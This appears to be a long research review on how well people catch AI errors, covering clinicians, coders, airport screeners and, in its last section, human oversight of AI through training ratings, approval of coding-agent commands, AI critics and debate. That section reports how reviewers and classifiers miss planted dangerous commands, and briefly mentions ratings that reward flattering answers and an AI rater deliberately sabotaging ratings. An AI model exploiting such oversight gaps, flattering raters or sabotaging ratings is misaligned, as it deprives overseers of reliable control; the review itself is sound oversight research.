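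Detection also fell unevenly. It dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, though the men's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centers where they had been highest at the start, which can happen when an ordinary period follows an unusually good one. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

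van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter, suggest that doctors may have shifted their effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the Polish study's authors called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

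A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
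|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

This is not a direct replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. Their results also do not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but doctors may improve for other reasons over three years.

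### Learning the job from a machine's answers

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their detection without it afterwards was about the same as before they used it. On average, they were 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first. Trainees might have improved over that time without AI, so the unchanged result could hide some lost learning. The trial had no group of trainees who never used AI, and every doctor had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so it can't show what happens to people who learn with AI from the start.

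*The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a model in which better software makes skills harder to keep. People learn by diagnosing the machine's failures and forget when they leave cases to it. Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *h* the share of cases that a person actively works through, *a* the skill gained from diagnosing one failure and *b* the skill lost on each case left to the machine. Skill holds steady or grows if:

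h ≥ b/(ap + b)

Suppose reviewers gain ten times as much skill from diagnosing a failure as they lose from leaving a case to the software. To keep their skill from declining, they must then work through half of all cases themselves when the software is wrong 10% of the time, and 91% when it is wrong 1% of the time. At the lower error rate, the software saves them very little work.

These figures assume that people learn nothing from the machine's right answers. If checking a right answer teaches a tenth as much as diagnosing a failure, the required shares fall to 34% and 48%. The risk remains, but it becomes much more manageable. Nobody has measured these quantities for clinical coders or catalogers, so the model is more useful for explaining the risk than for predicting its size.

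Beginners also have trouble catching errors while they learn. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 radiology experiment in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. This shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence beginners, but not that using AI had reduced their skill.

### Motivation after AI-assisted work

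People may also try less hard on their own after working with AI. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, describes four experiments by Wu and colleagues with 3,500 participants. The tasks included drafting an email and writing a performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and did a second alone, while others did both alone. Those who switched from AI to unaided work reported an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) and a 20% rise in boredom. The researchers think people felt less in control of work that AI had helped to produce, and so less connected to it.

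The results concern how people said they felt about writing, not how many errors they caught. They are most relevant to offices where staff alternate between approving suggestions and working without them, such as a coding department where coders also recode a sample blind. If they are bored after a morning of approvals, the blind sample will understate their skill. Wu and colleagues recommend rotating between assisted and independent tasks, although motivation fell when people moved from one to the other.

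### What indexers and catalogers believe

There is very little direct evidence on loss of skill among catalogers, coders and moderators. The MEDLINE records, the Easy-ICD trial and the Kaohsiung study include no tests of how well the same people worked unaided before and after they got used to software. Staff accounts of their own skills are easier to find.

Ruiz and Aronson's 2007 survey of medical indexers received replies from 48 of 127 people. The summary's figure of 75% lacking confidence in the program's suggestions may be too high, because in the detailed results only 30 of the 48 (63%) rejected the statement that they had confidence in the suggestions' accuracy. Less experienced indexers used the suggestions more, and several indexers used them for subjects they knew less well, so people relied on the program most where they were least able to notice its mistakes.

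Of the 28 indexers who used the program for at least half of their articles, 19 said it had improved their skills, while none of the other 20 did. People who find a tool helpful are more likely to use it, so this difference is weak evidence of the program's effect on skill. Twelve of the 28 also said that the suggestions encouraged them to add unnecessary headings. Some supervising indexers used the program's list to check whether their staff were relying on it too heavily.

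In *Leave the Judgment to Me*, Daniels, a cataloger, argues for human judgement using the example of a book about conservation and Indigenous sovereignty in Myanmar. The book describes the creation of the Salween Peace Park, but Daniels left the park out of the headings, having decided that readers looking for information about it would find little of use. When Daniels later tried an AI tool, its first suggestion was the park. Daniels suspects that starting from the tool's list would have made the choice of headings more superficial, and fears that relying on AI could make catalogers worse at evaluating its results.

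This is a plausible account of both anchoring and deskilling, but Daniels chose the headings before seeing the suggestions, so the example can't show what would have happened if the suggestions had come first. A library could test this by having catalogers who use AI assign headings to a few books without it every six months, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who don't use it.

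## Trials of ways to make reviewers catch more errors

### Answering before the suggestion appears

Daniels chose headings for the book about Myanmar before seeing the AI tool's list. An office can require that order by hiding each suggestion until the reviewer has entered a label. The reviewer then has to look at the item, and a mismatch between the two labels shows which items to check again.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that interrupt quick decisions to make people think. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In one version, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the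 suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing functions | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right answer over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy must have fallen when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% if we work back from the averages. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The drop could be due to chance, though, and if the true drop is smaller, forcing would help at lower error rates.

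The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) later tested forcing functions with AI-written plans and drafts, and few differences in overreliance between the functions remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

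*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo labeled short sentences in 11 languages by what they imply about a fictional speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. The team hid the model's labels until annotators had made their own judgments, citing Schroeder and colleagues' experiment as a reason. A senior expert then reviewed a random sample and some of the disagreements. If a case remained doubtful, the annotator's label stood.

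The model helped find omissions in the company's older labels. For eight of the nine attributes, more than 90% of the labels people had assigned were right, but people had often labeled only about half of the sentences that qualified. The share across the whole collection was probably higher, because the researchers had chosen about two disagreements for every agreement and had rewritten the guidelines since the first round.

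The project had no group of annotators who saw the model's labels first for comparison, so it shows that the rule is workable but not that it improved the labels. Duolingo reports cutting two weeks of labeling to about three hours, but that saving came not from the rule but from having a model assign the labels, using instructions based on the new guidelines.

Answering before seeing the software's label takes a reviewer as long as labeling without software. The office saves time only afterwards, because an expert has to check only the items on which the two disagree. This is the census offices' two-coder method with software as one of the coders, and it has the same weakness, that nobody rechecks an item on which both made the same mistake.

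### Making reviewers write down a reason

Asking reviewers to justify each decision in a sentence takes less of their time than asking them to write a full answer first. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (*Think Before You Accept*, 2026) tested written justifications in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately bad. One cited an invented or misapplied theory, and the others proposed irrelevant data, an illogical reading of the results and an unsuitable structure. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion and another 64 to do the same and explain each decision.

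Students who had to explain themselves accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They also accepted 86% of the good ones, compared with 81%, but that difference could be due to chance. Their catch rate was therefore 59% rather than 35%, with no sign of more overcorrection.

The reasons were often poor. Some students wrote only "it's reasonable", and some rejected every bad suggestion but gave the same three-word reason each time. The requirement may have worked mainly by slowing students down. It also made accepting a suggestion as much work as rejecting it, which the typing requirement in Beck and colleagues' experiment did not.

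Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for eight decisions was 297 seconds with explanations and 121 without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. The extra time is worthwhile when half the suggestions are bad. If software is wrong 4% of the time and the effect stays the same, reviewers would have to write about 104 explanations to catch one more error, which would take about 38 extra minutes. The effect may also fade, since someone who writes hundreds of explanations a day has good reason to start pasting them in.

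### When the machine supplies the reasons

An explanation from the software should help a reviewer by pointing to the evidence, but a fluent explanation can convince the reviewer even when the suggestion is wrong. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Harvard Business School, tested this with 72 experts and 156 community screeners at MIT Solve, which runs contests for social ventures. Both groups decided which of 48 real global health proposals should go through to the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, or a recommendation with written reasons.

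Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal with either kind of AI help. Written reasons made no significant difference when the AI's objection concerned a factual criterion. On criteria that called for personal judgment, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

Following the AI more often isn't necessarily a mistake. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the experiment by the technology firm Okoone, reports how screeners' decisions compared with the verdicts of four experts. Recommendations without reasons brought screeners closer to the experts, but adding reasons removed that improvement. The reasons made screeners more willing to reject proposals, so they let through fewer weak ones but turned down substantially more good ones. The experts' verdicts are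 open to dispute, as library headings are, but they suggest that the extra deference did some harm.

Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks and found that screeners who engaged more with the AI's factual objections overrode them more often, especially when the AI gave reasons. Explanations may therefore help people who use them to check the AI's objections, but it could also be that people who already doubted the AI clicked more.

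Explanations can also take attention away from the item. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. They liked the explanations, but their acceptance rate and confidence didn't change significantly. Expertise may offer little protection. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI's label was wrong, tutors who saw only the label were also wrong 66% of the time, and online workers 76%. When both groups saw written reasoning, the tutors no longer did significantly better.

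For clinical codes, this favors an explanation that the coder can verify in the record, such as a link to the line in the third day's notes that names the bacterium, over a paragraph on why pneumonia with no organism specified is the best code.

### Warnings and short lessons

The easiest step for employers is to give staff a page about the software's weaknesses. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 19 Estonian high school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. Another 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then solved eight math puzzles while viewing ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

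| | General introduction | Lesson on ChatGPT's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Ignored a right answer | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. The lesson made students more suspicious of everything, and they got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because there were so few students, the lesson may still have had a useful effect on wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 points fewer accepted to 13 points more. The researchers excluded five students who had skimmed the lesson in under 30 seconds. If that removed careless readers only from the lesson group, it would have made the lesson look better than it was.

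Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong advice. The effect may depend on the reader. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial helped people who had overrated their own performance and harmed those who had underrated it, so it made no significant difference overall. Longer teaching may work better. AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* describes a study of 116 middle school students, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. The students who attended judged the correctness of AI answers more accurately than the others, though the gains were modest.

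Warnings at the moment of decision can change behavior without improving detection. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), participants talked to AI systems that tried to steer their choices. They followed the AI's recommendation 72% of the time without warnings and 54% of the time with warnings during the conversation. None of the warnings made them better at flagging the manipulation. In an office where most suggestions are right, a general loss of trust like this would mostly lead reviewers to reject correct suggestions.

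### Planted threats at the airport

Seeding work with known errors gives reviewers more to find and lets them learn when they have missed one. Airports have done this for decades with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the messages that screeners see when they find the planted item, miss it, or raise an alarm over a bag with nothing planted in it.

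At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few planted items to take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at one European airport found 88% of the planted items, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). That rate is high for such rare targets, but screeners may recognize some of the images as fakes. When 51 professional screeners rated 600 of the airport's images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others were in places where a terrorist would not hide them.

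Even if screeners found every unrealistic item, which would have inflated the result the most, they still found 82% of the realistic ones ((88 − 34) ÷ 66). Real threats could be harder to find than either kind of item, because someone has tried to conceal them.

The 88% figure doesn't show that planting images improved screeners' performance, because there is no comparison with screeners who worked without them. Whether planted images improve performance was a central question in Maguire and Dunn's test plan for American baggage screening. The best evidence of improvement in coding work is still McKeon's old experiment with planted errors.

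In an office, seeding should work partly by making errors more common. If software is wrong on 20 of 1,000 items and a supervisor adds 50 items with seeded errors, the share of wrong suggestions rises from 2% to 6.7%. Reviewers should then need less evidence before they object, which would raise both the catch rate and the overcorrection rate. The supervisor has to restore the right label wherever a reviewer misses a seeded error.

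The seeded errors also need to resemble the software's real errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors but 55% of four-point errors. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even when the AI's rating was wrong. A supervisor can get realistic errors by reusing mistakes from earlier audits.

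Seeding gives quick feedback but only a rough estimate of each coder's catch rate. If a coder catches 7 of 10 seeded errors in a month, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. It would be unfair to send that coder for retraining without several months of results.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Many systems give people only the items on which the software has low confidence. If confidence tracks accuracy, reviewers spend their time on the items most likely to be wrong. Suppose software labels 10,000 items and gets 400 wrong, and the 1,000 items it marks as uncertain include 200 of those errors. Then one in five of the items people review is wrong, instead of one in 25, which should also help them stay alert.

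The other 200 errors are in the 9,000 items that nobody sees. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors put in front of them would catch 140 of the 400, or 35%, and even perfect reviewers would catch only half. In general:

Overall catch rate = share of errors sent to reviewers × catch rate on those errors

Routing therefore fails on confident mistakes, and these may be common. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested several routing rules on questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly alone, and the majority answer among lay people was correct on 49.9%. Routing raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have added about 85 correct answers,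 but the net gain was about four. The model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

A model with better-calibrated confidence, or reviewers who knew the subject, would probably have done better. How reviewers see the uncertain items also matters. On the questions where the model was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers with brief explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. They gained 17 points where the model was right and only 5 where it was wrong, which could be chance. In an experiment discussed in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, people became less accurate when they saw an uncertain AI assessment. An office that routes uncertain items to people should therefore probably also hide the model's suggestions.

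People should also check some of the cases that the machine doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food assistance program. Even when the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their error target, compared with 27 when ordinary review of unflagged cases was added.

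### Recoding one item in twenty

Blind recoding of a random sample shows roughly how many errors remain. Suppose an office has 10,000 finished records, of which 4% are wrong, and it recodes 5% of them. That takes 500 extra codings, and the sample should contain about 20 errors. The margin of error for the estimated error rate is:

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500) = 1.7 percentage points

The office would therefore estimate an error rate between roughly 2.3% and 5.7%, or 230 to 570 wrong records. An exact calculation gives a slightly lopsided range, from 2.5% to 6.1%. The estimate is too rough to tell 4% from 5%, but the office would probably detect a software update that doubled the error rate.

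The estimate of the catch rate is much less precise. If the software was originally wrong on 8% of the records, the sample contains about 40 machine errors. If reviewers corrected 20 of them, the estimated catch rate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 66%.

Recoding the sample corrects only about 20 of the 400 wrong records, so it is mainly useful for estimating the error rate. Recoding 500 items takes a little over eight hours at one minute per item, or 100 hours at 12 minutes per hospital stay, plus time to settle disagreements. Halving the margin of error would take 2,000 codings. Because 500 codings give almost the same precision for a million records as for 10,000, the method takes little work relative to the size of a large system.

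An office that uses routing should take part of the sample from the items that nobody reviewed. In the routing example, a sample of 500 of the 9,000 confident items would contain about 11 errors. That is enough to reveal the problem, and the coders can then search for other items with the same mistake.

### Comparing the gains and the costs

The experiments on forcing functions, written justifications and lessons used different tasks, but their results can be put on the same scale. The figures for correct suggestions rejected under forcing functions are estimates based on the published averages.

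| Change | Wrong suggestions not followed | Right suggestions rejected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing functions (Buçinca and colleagues) | 36% → 52% | 28% → 33% | Up to a full unaided answer |
| Written justification (Tao and colleagues) | 35% → 59% | 19% → 14% | About 22 seconds per suggestion |
| Short lesson (Puppart and Aru) | 44% → 51% | 19% → 37% | About 3 minutes, once |

Suppose each change had the same effect as in its trial in an office with 1,000 suggestions, 40 of them wrong. With forcing functions, reviewers would follow about 6 fewer wrong suggestions but reject about 48 more right ones. With the lesson, they would follow 3 fewer wrong suggestions but reject about 170 more right ones. With written justification, they would catch about 10 more errors, apparently without changing any correct labels to wrong ones, but it would take six hours.

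Those six hours could be spent in other ways. If labeling an item takes a minute, an infallible coder who relabeled all 1,000 items blind would need about 17 hours and would find the 26 errors that ordinary review had missed. That is also about 38 minutes per error, not counting the time to settle disagreements. For items that take much longer to label, written justification should take less time per error than blind relabeling. Putting the better coder first takes no extra time. The small bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment produced no improvement.

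Written justification has the best evidence for raising the catch rate without increasing overcorrection. Forcing functions also raise the catch rate, but they didn't improve overall accuracy. Seeding probably raises the catch rate too, judging by McKeon's verifiers. The short lesson mainly lowered acceptance of correct and incorrect labels alike, and the warnings in *AI Watchdog* may have done the same. Written explanations from the AI tended to increase acceptance. Routing determines which errors reviewers see, and blind recoding determines whether the office knows about the rest, but neither makes reviewers better at checking.

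Of the experiments with AI suggestions, only the one at MIT Solve was part of an organization's real selection process. Nobody has run a controlled field test of first answers, written justifications or short lessons with catalogers, clinical coders or moderators, and the long record of seeding comes from airports. Such a test wouldn't have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 35% to 59%, researchers would need about 64 wrong suggestions in each of two groups. At an error rate of 4%, each group would need about 1,600 items, all recoded blind. It would need somewhat more if reviewers differ greatly in skill.

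## What the evidence means for human oversight of AI systems

A field test like that needs people who can label each item blind. For a long program or research report written by an AI system, an independent check could take days, and sometimes nobody can do it. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise such systems anyway. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions that stress different difficulties. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The statistical agencies knew the first difficulty well but rarely faced the second, because a clerk who missed a wrong occupation code could usually have worked out the right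 one with more time.

People check an AI system's work at three points. They rate its answers during training, review what it produces, and approve the actions of *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

### Ratings used in training

Developers have people rate or compare large numbers of a chatbot's answers. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and the developers use its predictions to score the chatbot's answers in further training. Like coders and moderators, the raters work through long queues of similar items, most of them acceptable. But there is often no reference answer, and a rater may not know enough law or medicine to tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* that such ratings can reward answers that only look good, including flattering or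 misleading ones.

Collecting more ratings won't help if most raters are likely to prefer the same fluent wrong answer, because a majority vote makes that mistake more common, as it can with rare errors. A mistaken rating can do more damage than a wrong subject heading because it affects how the model answers other questions. If raters saw another model's verdicts first, their ratings will lean toward that model, as the crowd workers' labels did.

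### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents often ask the user's permission before they run a command. Of the three kinds of sign-off, this is the closest to routine classification, since the prompts are short and repetitive and the commands are nearly always harmless. But an office can correct a wrong classification code after an audit, while a bad command may delete a database at once. Whether a command is safe can also depend on what the agent did forty steps earlier.

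Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users may well click through without reading, as Anthropic infers from this rate, but the rate can't establish that. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a flawless reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%, more than these users did. Most of the users' rejections would then have had other reasons, such as wanting the work done differently.

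The 97% also excludes commands that never produced a prompt. Nearly half of the command-line version's active users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The figure may therefore exclude the most careless users and many of the safest commands.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has a separate AI agent take over these approvals. The agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. That rate is no better evidence of how well the agent checks actions than the 97% figure is of how well people check them.

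Anthropic also measured the catch rate directly by planting errors. It hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in a test environment, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. Anthropic's classifier, which approves or blocks commands automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands.

| Dangerous commands | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
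|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If people had reviewed every command alongside the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands were evidently hard for both, so human review added even less than we would expect from its low catch rate.

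Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people look less closely as errors become rare, though testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts. The testers had no data of their own to lose, which could have made them careless, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in this experiment, and it published the results while promoting the classifier as a replacement for the prompts. Even so, testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so these objections probably don't change the basic result.

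Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those that used manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. A plan is easier to discuss than a command, and users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% isn't a rate of errors caught. But the difference suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with hundreds of small ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky an action is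 and whether it can be reversed. Anthropic made the classifier the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Approving Claude Code's plan doesn't replace that review, because the agent can run a dangerous command that wasn't in the plan.

### Reviewing work that is better than one's own

Like machine-suggested classification codes, AI-written reports and programs are numerous, and much of their content is right. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says that the amount of AI-written code soon exceeds what people can check thoroughly. Unlike a classification task, a programming task doesn't have one right answer, and a mistake can be anywhere in the program. The reviewer may also be worse at the task than the model.

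A randomized trial at Yale (Merali 2025, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*) bears on this last difficulty. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes each, some alone and the others with help from one of 13 AI models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Merali also had the models do the analytical and writing tasks by themselves.

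| Average grade out of 7 | Model alone | Person using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0–6.0 | about 4.3 |

People working without AI averaged 3.5 on these tasks. Any model helped them, but a stronger model didn't improve the final grade more than a weak one did. Participants earned an extra $15 for a grade of 5 or higher, so many of those with the strongest models would probably have earned more by submitting the model's own answer.

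Merali concludes that participants degraded the best models' work. That goes further than the trial's design allows, because participants did the task themselves with access to a chatbot, rather than reviewing finished answers. Some may have asked it only for a few facts and never seen an answer that would have scored a 6. The trial therefore shows that people failed to get the models' best work into their own, which isn't quite the same as review erasing the gains. Some gains also remained, since each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explore one possible explanation for the shortfall, that people who misjudge an AI's capability change how much effort they put in.

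The results resemble earlier findings. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that these teams lost accuracy when they made decisions but gained when they created content. Teams usually beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, and fell short of the AI when the AI was better. Recchia and colleagues add that the overall loss isn't clear in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone.

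Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test. If the AI alone is right 90% of the time, the person 70% and the team 85%, the team fails even though it is far more accurate than the person. This can also be the wrong comparison for oversight. An organization may require review because it doesn't trust the AI to act alone, and it might accept more small mistakes in return for stopping a few disastrous ones. But that trade makes sense only if reviewers stop the disastrous mistakes, and average accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

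### Help from a second AI

If the reviewer can't find a mistake unaided, another AI could point it out. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize AI output. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT beat individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. There was also a trade-off between finding more real problems and inventing fewer false ones.

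Newer AI critics show the same strength and weakness. In *PRISM* (2026), which tested reviews of scientific papers, one AI reviewer found 64% of a pool of critical flaws, while human reviews found 31%. At least 4% of the flaws that AI reviewer raised were invented, as were at least 16% of another AI reviewer's. The pool may also lack flaws that every reviewer missed. Trębacz reports, in a talk with the same title as the 2025 article, that an AI reviewer covers all internal code changes at OpenAI and that 80% of reactions to it are positive. Those reactions can't measure the catch rate, because developers don't react to bugs that nobody has noticed.

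Trębacz describes this code review as scalable oversight in practice, whereas *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what the term means. AI already helps people with large volumes of work, but that doesn't show that it lets them supervise a system more capable than they are.

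Jain and colleagues ran the most informative test of such help. People and an AI rater judged whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with carefully made human labels. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The researchers then replaced the AI's verdicts on the 280 sentences where it was least confident with the majority verdict of several people, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when those people could see search results and quotations that the AI had found on the web.

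The AI made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences sent to people. Better help for the reviewers could not have caught the other 125, because no person saw them. Sending people only the uncertain cases usually has this weakness.

Of the nine versions of AI help the researchers tested, only one made people significantly more accurate overall on the uncertain sentences than they were with no help. It showed search results and quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. It raised accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI was right and left it about the same, at 64%, where the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong.

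Even the best version stopped helping as people gained practice. In a later round, people working alone had improved to 82.7% over the full set of sentences, and the quotations no longer helped. A version with the AI's verdict and confidence now made them perform worse. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the people who saw the quotations took part later than those who worked without help.

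Recchia and colleagues tested harder questions and got a less encouraging result. They asked 192 people about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot whose answers were right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards. Someone who copied the chatbot's answer every time would have scored higher without catching any errors. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

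Half of the participants in the first study also read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. They followed the chatbot less readily and did better on the questions it got wrong, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Showing people arguments for both answers is a simple form of *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63% to 70%, while a single AI adviser left it at about 60%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit for people. But in Jain and colleagues' study, showing two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt.

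Part of the explanation may be the comparison with a single adviser. Recchia and colleagues note that experiments often assign the adviser to the wrong side half the time, which makes trusting it much riskier than trusting a system that is usually right. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate against other methods for agents in real use. One alternative, having people or models check each step of the AI's reasoning, has worked mainly in mathematics and programming, where a step often has an answer that can be checked.

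### Can people check what they couldn't check alone?

Jain and colleagues' results support the hopeful view that people can supervise tasks they can't do themselves. An AI can search for evidence and break a long answer into claims, leaving the person to judge whether a quotation supports a sentence. People and AI systems also fail on different items often enough that each can correct some of the other's mistakes. Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become better overall, because human values change and an AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings.

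Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has argued the opposite case about government. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect. The policies also let an agency adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and let the agency and the software's maker blame that person for any that get through. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

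This argument doesn't assume that reviewers are lazy. Overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, as Green says in a news item by Hindi (2025), *Green*. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that governments still rely on human oversight as a remedy, both in the White House's policy framework for AI and in new state bills.

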